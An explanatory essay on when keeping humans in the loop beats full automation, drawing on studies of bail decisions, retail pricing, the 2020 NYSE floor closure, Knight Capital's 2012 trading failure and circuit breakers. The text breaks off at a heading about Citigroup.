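# When keeping humans in the loop has paid off against full automation, and what that says about competition and oversight

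## What does it mean for a human in the loop to pay off?

Software now makes or proposes many decisions that people used to make alone, such as the price of a coat, the size of a loan, the reading of a scan, or whether to hold a suspect before trial. Many of the organisations that use it have a person check the results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines this human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

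With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a case until a person decides or approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, the system decides and acts, and nobody can intervene in time to change the result.

A well-known worry is that competition will eliminate human oversight even where everybody would rather keep it. A firm or an army that drops the human check becomes faster and cheaper than rivals that keep it, the argument goes, so those rivals must drop it too or lose.

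Something like this may be happening in software development. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code, and in its manual mode it stops to ask the user's permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business customers who use auto mode, which lets the agent proceed by itself, ship about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to switch, so part of the gap may reflect differences between teams that switch and teams that don't. Anthropic also found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If so, the check these teams gave up was worth little, and losing it is a weak argument against competition. We need to know how much a check was worth before we can judge the harm of losing it.

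### Four jobs for a person

"Human in the loop" is a loose phrase. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe many roles that regulators might want the human to play. *Principles into Practice*, which is about military AI, criticizes many people who use the phrase for never defining which loop they mean. It helps to ask what the person does, and four jobs cover most real arrangements.

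One option is for a person to approve every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks this as the strongest form of control, because nothing happens without approval, but also as the slowest, and says it decays into rubber-stamping when cases come fast. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but careless users would produce a similar one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also makes rubber-stamping more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. It recommends planting faults and counting how many the reviewer catches.

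The machine can instead decide the cases in which it is confident and refer the doubtful ones to a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants judge whether statements were true or false, and gave some of them an AI model's probability estimate. The best policy they found divided the cases in this way. People who saw a confident estimate gave it too little weight and would have scored higher by copying it, so it was better to leave those cases to the model. The estimated gain over full automation on this task became negligible when a leading model of mid-2026 replaced the experiment's 2024 model. The arrangement also depends on the machine recognising its doubtful cases and handing them over. The EDPS describes a welfare system that ought to alert an official when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income,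 and points out that without an explicit handover mechanism, a system may carry on even when it registers high uncertainty.

A person can also watch a running system with stop authority, meaning both the power and the practical ability to halt it. The machine can then work at its own speed. The watcher needs enough time to react, a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones, and enough rank to intervene. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to EDPS.

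The last job is to take over when the machine fails. The person may do nothing for long stretches and then have to perform the whole task, perhaps within seconds. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A system can't warn the person about a failure it hasn't detected. Being on standby also erodes skill, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers practise the task unaided on a schedule.

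Organisations can combine these jobs according to the stakes, for example by requiring approval above a certain sum of money and monitoring below it. A checklist from EDPS (2026) follows the same principle, with more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and lighter oversight where it is low.

### The machine alone as the yardstick

Suppose a hospital reports that doctors find more tumours with an AI tool than without it. This shows that the tool helps, but it leaves open whether the doctors add anything, because the tool alone might have found even more. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) make the general point in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when the machine is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by always following its advice. It is then unclear, legal and ethical reasons aside, why the person should take part.

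Judging whether a human in the loop pays off means comparing three results: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured all three. On average, the combination did clearly better than the person alone and somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The paper illustrates the spread with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who ran the same set-up on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and people with the machine 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. People did better with the machine than without it on both tasks, but adding a person to the machine improved accuracy only on the bird images.

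Outside the laboratory, we often can't tell how well the machine would have done alone, because people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A court learns whether a defendant would offend while awaiting trial only if the defendant is released, and a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges with an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would hold, so their cases show how such people behave when released. The economists used this to estimate how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have occurred if the algorithm had made the decisions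 while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. Judges who overrode the algorithm's decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The 10% who did better than the algorithm seem to have made good use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances.

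A study in Dane County, Wisconsin, found the opposite. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomised whether a judge saw a risk-scoring tool's recommendation, then calculated the range within which the tool's own performance must lie. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge more accurate, and the tool alone did worse than the judge, notably by recommending cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, which removes any difference in harshness between judge and algorithm, and harshness was much of what was wrong with the Wisconsin tool. A comparison with the machine alone therefore needs to specify how strictly the machine is set.

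### Better for whom?

Keeping a human in the loop can pay off in three ways that are easy to confuse. Outcomes may improve, with fewer wrong diagnoses or fewer missed court dates. The employer may earn more or stay in business longer. People who don't pay for the human's check may also benefit from it, as pedestrians do from an alert driver.

Whether human involvement pays off can depend on whether it is judged by sales, profit or benefit to shoppers, as pricing at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, shows. An algorithm sets prices by default, and managers who specialise in a category such as men's outdoor wear may replace its price with a lower one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports a 15-day experiment that blocked, on randomly chosen groups of products, the half of these overrides that a company forecast rated worst.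 Prices on those products rose by about 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit rose by 237%. The overrides had therefore greatly increased sales and given shoppers lower prices, but they had reduced profit.

### The override rule

Simple arithmetic shows when a human reviewer is worth having. Let r be the share of cases in which the reviewer overrides the machine. Let h be the share of those overrides that correct a machine error; the rest replace a right answer with a wrong one. Each correction gains B, each wrong override loses L, and reviewing each case costs c, including the cost of delay.

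When the person agrees with the machine, the result is the same as for the machine alone, so agreement contributes only its cost. The overrides do all the work. Averaged over all cases, they gain rhB from corrections and lose r(1 − h)L from spoiled answers. The person therefore pays off when

r[hB − (1 − h)L] > c

If review were free, the condition would reduce to hB > (1 − h)L, which rearranges to

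h > L / (B + L)

If a person overrides 3% of 10,000 cases and is right in 40% of those overrides, 120 of the 300 overrides correct an error and 180 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The table gives the result for two values of B, with L at $1,000 in both.

| | B = $1,000 | B = $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 errors corrected | +$120,000 | +$1,080,000 |
| 180 right answers spoiled | −$180,000 | −$180,000 |
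| Net, before review costs | −$60,000 | +$900,000 |
| Break-even h, ignoring review costs | 50% | 10% |

The reviewer is wrong more often than right, and equally so in both columns. If a missed error costs no more than a false alarm, using this reviewer loses money even when the review is free. If a missed error costs nine times as much, the reviewer gains $90 per case, so the review is worth buying at any price below that. An accuracy score can't show whether review is worth buying, because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

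The rule can also be used to infer the quality of overrides from the change in accuracy. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so every override is either right or wrong, and accuracy weights the two equally. When people lowered accuracy from the machine's 73% to 69%, more than half of their overrides must have been wrong. If a reviewer never overrides, r is zero, so the left side of the rule is also zero and there is no benefit to offset c.

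Which of the four jobs the person does matters mostly because it affects c. If the machine refers only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and the same 300 overrides occur among them, each review can cost up to $900, instead of $90, before it stops paying off. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a related rule for choosing which cases to refer. A case is worth reviewing when review would lower the chance of error by more than the review cost divided by the loss from an error. If a review costs $5, an error costs $500 and reviewers still get 2% wrong, then a case is worth reviewing once the machine is more than 3% likely to be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when there are too few reviewers, the best policy is to send them the cases with the largest expected saving first, so each additional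 reviewer saves less than the one before.

Averages of h and B can hide differences between overrides. Zalando's managers overrode about 7% of prices, and when Huelden and colleagues blocked all of the overrides in a second experiment, covering some 650,000 products, profit did not change significantly overall. However, the overrides that the forecast rated above the median had been raising profit, and blocking those reduced it. The managers knew about shifting fashions that were not in the algorithm's data, and they also set one discount for every country, which the algorithm did not. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found a similar split at a car-parts retailer, where managers' overrides lowered profit overall but did better than the software on products in their growth stage. In both firms the sensible policy is to keep some overrides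 and block others.

B can vary even more than h. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes automatic pricing software that put a textbook on sale for $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Catching one such error may save enough to cover years of checks that find nothing, but a short trial would probably not include one. The rule also treats cases as separate, though one can affect another. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) explains that a manager's override changes the sales data from which the algorithm learns, so one intervention can improve or damage later recommendations.

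Whether review pays off also depends on whose B is counted. Suppose each error that the reviewer catches would have cost $9,000, of which the firm would bear $1,000 and its customers the rest. The customers' $8,000 is an external cost because it falls on people who did not choose how much checking to do. The left-hand column of the table then shows the result for the firm, a loss of $60,000, and the right-hand column shows the result for everyone combined. Such a firm has reason to dismiss the reviewer even if it has no competitors. If the firm instead bears the full $9,000 and review costs $20 a case, a rival that drops the check saves $20 on each case but gives up $90 in avoided losses.

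## Did stock trading get worse when the human floor traders left?

Organisations seldom remove people from a partly automated system and keep it running, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) came close in 2020. It closed its trading floor on 23 March because of COVID-19, continued trading electronically, and began letting floor traders back in on 26 May. Of two teams of economists who studied this period, one concluded that trading got worse without the floor, and the other that the closing auction, the most important trading event of the day, got better.

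### What floor traders do

By 2020 the NYSE ran the last stock-trading floor in the United States, and computers already handled about 80% of its volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). The people working there were floor brokers and designated market makers. Floor brokers carry out large orders for clients such as investment funds, looking for the best price. Designated market makers each have a duty to keep trading orderly in a list of stocks. They must always offer both to buy and to sell, and they run the auctions that open and close the day. Algorithms do most of their quoting, and the people step in mainly at the auctions and when trading becomes unstable.

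Economists judge a market partly by its bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price any buyer is offering for a share and the lowest price any seller is asking. If those prices are $50.00 and $50.02, a person who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents, so a narrower spread makes trading cheaper. Economists also look at the pricing error, the difference between a share's price and the value that the available information supports. They can't observe that value directly, so they estimate the error from price movements that soon reverse.

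The closing auction sets each stock's official price for the day, which funds use to value their holdings. The exchange collects buy and sell orders and at 4:00 pm picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. In the last minutes before that, it publishes a running forecast of the price, the number of shares that would trade and the number that would go unmatched. Traders use the forecast to decide whether to join. These auctions grew from about 4% of trading volume in 2011 to almost 11% in 2018, according to *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020).

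At the time, ordinary orders for the NYSE's closing auction had to arrive by 3:50 pm, and traders could not withdraw them afterwards except to correct a mistake. Floor brokers could also use D-Orders (short for "discretionary orders"), which they could enter, change or cancel until ten seconds before the close. D-Orders made up about a third of auction volume, but the published forecast left them out until 3:55 pm. A broker may use judgment in handling a D-Order, but the advantage of acting late comes from the exchange's rules, and a computer could cancel an order at 3:59 pm just as well if the rules allowed it.

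### The closure as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event makes the change that a researcher would make in a laboratory. Here, the virus determined when the floor closed. Earlier shutdowns, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during Hurricane Sandy, had halted all trading at the exchange, but this one closed only the floor and left the electronic market open.

The NYSE's own researchers found that spreads were wider in the three weeks after the floor closed than in the month before, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the first period was a historic crash and the second a rebound, so spreads could have changed for many other reasons.

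Both teams of economists used a method called difference-in-differences. They also measured what happened to stocks listed on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that has no floor and so had none to close, and subtracted that change:

effect of the closure = (NYSE during − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq during − Nasdaq before)

Just before the closure, the volume matched at 3:55 pm was 56% of the final volume in the NYSE's closing auction. During the closure, it was 84%. Nasdaq's figure barely moved, so the estimated effect is about 28 percentage points. If Nasdaq's figure had also risen by 10 points, the estimate would have been 18.

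The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups of stocks equally, such as general panic. It works only if the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same had the floor remained open. That might not hold here, because Nasdaq lists many technology companies and the NYSE lists many older industrial ones, and the pandemic affected them differently.

### Two studies of the same two months

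Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, found that spreads widened and pricing errors grew when the floor closed. The errors became 2–6% larger, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Spreads as a percentage of the share price grew by 11%, Rearick reports in *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*. On the $50 share above, that would widen a 2-cent spread to 2.22 cents. A fund buying $10 million of the stock at the asking price pays half the spread, so its cost would rise from $2,000 to $2,220. The extra $220 is small for one trade, but such increases add up to a large sum across a market that trades billions of shares a day. Roesch told Rearick that the cost falls mainly on institutions, because they trade more often and in larger amounts.

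In a 2020 draft of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the economists reported the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions. They reasoned that supplying shares to buyers and cash to sellers is least routine at those times, and so hardest to automate.

The floor reopened in stages, which let Brogaard and colleagues study separately what different people and powers contributed. On 26 May about 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, came back along with D-Orders, while the market makers stayed at home. On 17 June some market makers returned and could run auctions by hand again, though the exchange still barred them from accepting spoken bids and offers, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020). The economists conclude that meeting in person passes on valuable information that algorithms lack. This is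 soft information, or relevant knowledge missing from the data the machine receives, such as a hint that a large seller is nearly finished. Roesch gives a second reason, that clients can allow a broker some latitude in how to handle an order.

Hu and Murphy looked only at the closing auction. Their estimates for the NYSE relative to Nasdaq are below (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent).

| | When the floor closed | When it reopened |
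|---|---|---|
| Share of final volume already matched at 3:55 pm | up 28 points | down 29 points |
| Error in the forecast of the closing price at 3:55 pm | down over 100 basis points | up over 100 basis points |
| Unmatched orders relative to matched ones at 3:55 pm | down 6 points | up 17 points |
| Gap between the closing price and the last price before it | up 4.0 basis points | down 1.9 basis points |

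The first three rows show improvements, all of which vanished when the brokers returned. These improvements are also consistent with longer-term data from 2011 to 2018, when the NYSE's forecast price shortly before 3:55 pm was typically more than 100 basis points away from the eventual closing price, compared with about 10 on Nasdaq.

### Why the results differ

Much of the improvement that Hu and Murphy found was an almost automatic result of losing D-Orders. The exchange rejected all D-Orders while the floor was closed, so they fell from about 30% of closing volume to zero, and orders that had to be in by 3:50 pm rose from 50% to 70%. The forecast at 3:55 pm became more accurate because a large group of traders could no longer wait until later. This helps everyone who relies on the forecast, but it isn't strong evidence about the brokers' skill. The NYSE could have got much the same improvement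 with every broker at work by changing the deadline or, as Hu and Murphy suggest, by including D-Orders in the forecast from the start.

It is less clear whether the closing price itself improved. The last row of the table appears to show a deterioration, consistent with the results of Brogaard and colleagues. Hu and Murphy reply that a jump at the close may reflect real news, and that the better test is whether the price reverses by the next morning. In normal times the NYSE does badly on this test. About two-thirds of a jump in its auctions reverses overnight, against roughly a quarter to a third on Nasdaq. But the 2020 paper found that the closure made no statistically significant difference to these reversals. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, in the journal *Management Science*, focuses on the reversals and attributes them to large last-minute imbalances, especially in stocks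 where high broker fees may discourage competition. It says that evidence from the closure supports a causal interpretation, which is a stronger claim about prices than the 2020 results could support.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brogaard and colleagues measured the cost and accuracy of trading, while Hu and Murphy's clearest results concern how much traders knew before the auction. Hu and Murphy cite an early draft of the other study and accept that the floor may have some value during the trading day. Informal talk on the floor may have narrowed spreads while the brokers' late orders left other investors less informed before the auction.

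A bigger problem with treating the closure as a test of humans against machines is that many of the humans kept working. Market makers carried on from home. NYSE (2020) told traders that market makers could still open and close stocks electronically, and that it expected no change in their quotes during the day because algorithms already supplied the vast majority of them. The closure ended face-to-face contact, the brokers' trading and manual auctions, but people still supervised the algorithms. We therefore can't tell from the results how the market would have done under full automation.

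Some rules changed too. A market maker working from home could set an auction price only within 10% of a reference price, usually the previous close or the latest trade. Beyond that limit, the exchange's system took over, and it did not guarantee to fill every order. Such limits could matter in a week of violent price swings, and any harm they caused would look in the data like the effect of losing human judgment.

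The market turmoil is harder to rule out as an explanation. Brogaard and colleagues compared each NYSE stock with a similar one on Nasdaq, which helps, but two companies of the same size can still have very different prospects in a pandemic. Hu and Murphy suggest that broken supply chains, which hurt NYSE-listed firms more than technology firms, may explain why closing prices jumped more in their own data. The same objection applies to the wider spreads in the other study. Turmoil is a less likely explanation for a change that appeared when the floor closed and disappeared when it reopened, because its effects would have to start and stop on the same dates. The volume matched by 3:55 pm fits this pattern very well. The jump in closing prices fits it only partly, since about half of the increase remained after the floor reopened.

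Within weeks, Nasdaq's chief economist published another comparison, *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020). He set out to show that the NYSE's human model did worse in the crash, and Nasdaq's large stocks did trade more cheaply on most measures. But some of his figures favour the floor. Late in the day, Nasdaq's spreads were 13% lower than the NYSE's while the floor was open and 25% lower after the floor shut down. Around the opening, however, Nasdaq's advantage shrank from 48% to 38% after the shutdown. These are raw averages from a single month, without the matching and controls of the academic studies, but Nasdaq, as a rival, had no motive to produce the late-day result. The opening result fits poorly with the draft's claim that floor traders matter most in the first half hour.

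NYSE market makers worked remotely again from 28 December 2020 to 22 January 2021. The exchange's own *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) reports that once they were back, the price at which a stock resumed trading after a halt was closer to its later prices. The NYSE credits the market makers' judgment, but it had a commercial interest in that conclusion and used no comparison group, and volume and volatility rose in the same weeks.

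### Two earlier steps towards automation

The NYSE had been automating the floor's work for years before the sudden pandemic closure, and two earlier changes had opposite effects on trading costs.

Until 2003, specialists at the NYSE, the predecessors of today's market makers, updated the exchange's published best prices by hand. A system called autoquote then took over, publishing a new quote whenever the orders on the exchange's books changed. The NYSE introduced autoquote in some stocks before others, and *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used this to compare stocks that had it with stocks that did not yet have it. Fresher quotes made it easier for algorithms to trade, and spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies.

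The Hybrid market went further, letting far more orders trade electronically without passing through anyone on the floor. The exchange introduced it for two stocks on 6 October 2006 (Scott, 2006, *Will NYSE traders leave the floor?*) and extended it to the rest over the following months. Hendershott and Moulton, in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, found that trades went through faster, but that trading costs rose as floor activity fell. Short-lived price swings also increased, and traders on the floor cooperated less. People who deal with each other every day have a reason to be fair, because they may need a favour later. An anonymous electronic market weakens that incentive.

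Autoquote replaced a clerical task, copying numbers from one place to another, which a person could only do more slowly than a machine. Hybrid replaced some of the bargaining, along with the relationships and soft information that were part of it. The findings of Brogaard and colleagues fit this pattern. We can't learn much from either change about today's algorithms, which are far better than those of 2007. Even the algorithms in use during the 2020 closure are now more than six years old.

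### Does the floor pay for itself?

Narrower spreads benefit investors, but the exchange gains only if those spreads attract more trading or listings, or if it can charge for the floor in some other way.

If investors valued the floor highly, the NYSE should have lost a lot of business without it. In May 2020 the trade group SIFMA saw no significant drop in market share, according to *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (Lincoln Daily News). But SIFMA's July update, *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), put the NYSE group's share of US stock trading at 21.8% in the second quarter, down 2.5 percentage points from the first, while Nasdaq's share fell by only 0.3 points. SIFMA notes that the trend reversed in June, after the floor had reopened.

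However, its figures don't tie the recovery closely to the floor. Compared with the start of the year, the NYSE group's share was down 4.1 points on 29 April, 2.8 points on 26 May and 1.7 points on 30 June, so more than half of the recovery had come by the day the first brokers returned. Daily shares also fluctuate a good deal, and the monthly average rose by just 0.2 points from May to June. Much trading was also leaving the exchanges in those months, which some people attributed to a boom in small investors buying low-priced stocks. At most, the NYSE lost a modest amount of business for a short time because of the closure. All-electronic competitors had already worn away the exchange's once-dominant position, as McCrank (2020) points out in *NY Stock Exchange Partially Reopens Trading Floor; Traders, Staff Sign Liability Waivers*, so the floor did not protect that position over the longer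 run.

D-Orders are the floor's clearest source of income. Exchanges charge for trades in the closing auction, and a D-Order can cost more than twice as much as an ordinary order. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought the NYSE between $52 million and $101 million in 2018, out of a reported $149 million in auction fees.

They call this additional revenue at one point, but it is an estimate of all D-Order fees. The exchange would have kept part of the money without the floor, since many of these customers switched to ordinary closing orders when the floor closed. Suppose that D-Orders were 35% of auction volume and cost twice as much as other orders. They would then have brought in about $77 million of the $149 million, including roughly $39 million that customers paid above the ordinary price. That is still a good reason to keep a floor, but a much weaker reason to believe that human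 judgment wins in competition, because the customers are paying for a later deadline that the exchange denies to everyone else, and other investors get poorer forecasts as a result.

Hu and Murphy mention a more charitable reading, in which the privileges at the close may partly subsidise market making. The firms that act as market makers also have operations on the floor, and they must keep offering narrow spreads all day. If so, investors get back some of what they lose at 3:55 pm during the rest of the day, though nobody has measured whether the trade-off is fair.

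Meanwhile, the human part of the floor's work has kept shrinking. The number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred before the pandemic. In July 2021, regulators approved a rule that permanently excluded floor brokers' spoken orders from the closing auction but kept D-Orders (Federal Register, 2021). In March 2026, they approved removing market makers from another manual procedure, in which a broker matches one client's buy order with another's sell order (Federal Register, 2026).

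*NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025) explains that floor brokers' entry of D-Orders is now automated too, and has gone only through outside systems since 29 August 2025. As brokers moved to these systems, the share of D-Orders arriving in the last ten seconds before the deadline rose from 4.45% to 13.4%. D-Orders are more popular than ever, and now account for about 60% of the volume of orders waiting in the auction for large NYSE-listed companies as the close approaches.

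The floor is also useful for publicity. *At 234, the New York Stock Exchange is leading the next era* (Erlichman, 2026) describes independent creators and the exchange's own content team reporting from it. This publicity may help the NYSE attract listings, but it depends more on the floor being famous than on brokers working there.

A rule change in the summer of 2026 may show what D-Order customers have been paying for. The NYSE now counts D-Orders in its published imbalance figures from ten minutes before the close and no longer lets brokers cancel them in the last minute, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks* (2026). This is close to the remedy that Hu and Murphy proposed six years earlier. If customers keep using D-Orders as heavily as before, they probably value the chance to decide late. A drop in use would mean that much of the floor's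 income came from hiding orders from other investors.

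## What did trading firms lose when nobody stopped a faulty order in time?

People kept supervising the trading algorithms while the New York floor was closed. A firm that supervises its algorithms badly can lose a lot of money quickly. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

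### Knight's 45 minutes

Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

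In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting on each order, known as a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. The technician who copied the code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

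At about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, 212 parent orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which sent out even more orders.

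The loss almost bankrupted Knight, according to Finance Magnates (2013). Eleven months later, its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, and lost its independence.

### Could a person have stopped it?

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a working limit would have tripped within about a second.

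Knight also had no proper alarm. Its main risk screen relied on someone watching it, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but the account mixed shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position had come from.

Staff also had no instructions about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They must have had a technical way to stop the router, because they eventually did, but authority to stop a system also requires knowing that you may use it and when.

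A person had enough time to act. The e-mails began 89 minutes before the market opened, long enough to compare the software on eight servers. The 45 minutes after the open proved too short to diagnose the fault but were long enough to switch the router off. If the positions built up at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of them. But a halt would also have held up customers' genuine orders, and the router handled at least 1% of all US share trading. The staff were in effect choosing between a certain small loss and an unknown large one, without guidance and with an out-of-date screen.

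Knight knew how to build a better control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could fail in a similar way.

### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

Two years before Knight's failure, an automatic control halted a market during a collapse. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund's algorithm aimed to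 sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose.

By 2:45:28 less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME, said the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software then stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. Nobody at the exchange had to decide anything that afternoon, because people there had chosen the trigger and the length of the pause beforehand.

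The recovery began just after the pause, but that doesn't prove the pause caused it. The recovery didn't begin because the big seller had finished, since the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Many individual stocks, which did not yet have automatic pauses across all exchanges, kept falling after 2:45, which also suggests that the pause helped. But buyers might have come back to the E-mini anyway once it was cheap enough, and a single event isn't enough to tell.

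Regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks the following month. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied 1,513 of them on Nasdaq, comparing each with similar price movements from before the rule existed. The pauses tended to break a runaway rise or fall and helped the market find a new price. They also increased volatility for up to half an hour and widened the bid-ask spread. Traders began to bet against the runaway movement even before a pause started, and orders settled around a new price soon after it began. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that the existence of the rule matters more than the length of the pause, which would mean that pauses don't work mainly by giving people time to think.

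Evidence on market-wide halts is more divided. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall, and that price swings grow as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry body, found no such effect in the four US halts of March 2020 and reported that prices stabilised afterwards. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) find that China's halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. The exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, but the American and Chinese results could both be right, since the halts were designed differently and the markets had different investors.

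A market-wide or single-stock pause is also a poor substitute for a firm's own off switch. In the simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a halt limited the damage from erroneous orders because the error lasted for a fixed time and the market was shut for part of it. Knight's error had no fixed end, so a pause of a few minutes would have helped only if its staff had used the time to disconnect the router.

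### From approving trades to setting limits

Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second during the failure, far too many for a person to approve one by one. Even in normal operation, requiring a person to approve every child order would defeat the purpose of the system. People left this part of the work partly because of competition on speed. Regulation also contributed. Diamond and Kuan (2017) explain in *Are the stock markets “rigged”?* that a 2007 rule let brokers pass over a better price on the NYSE's manual floor and trade on an automated exchange instead.

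People now make their decisions before and after the trade. Beforehand, they set limits on the size, price and total value of orders, which software enforces. Afterwards, they supervise the results and can use a kill switch, which immediately cuts a system or a whole firm off from the market. A breached limit can also trigger a kill switch automatically.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must write down its controls and procedures and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.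 The rule makes named people answerable for the limits but doesn't require anyone to approve individual trades.

Knight had been subject to this rule for a year when its router failed. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied, but in their review they mostly listed the existing controls and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Evidently, a firm under a legal duty to supervise can complete the paperwork without having a working limit.

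### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

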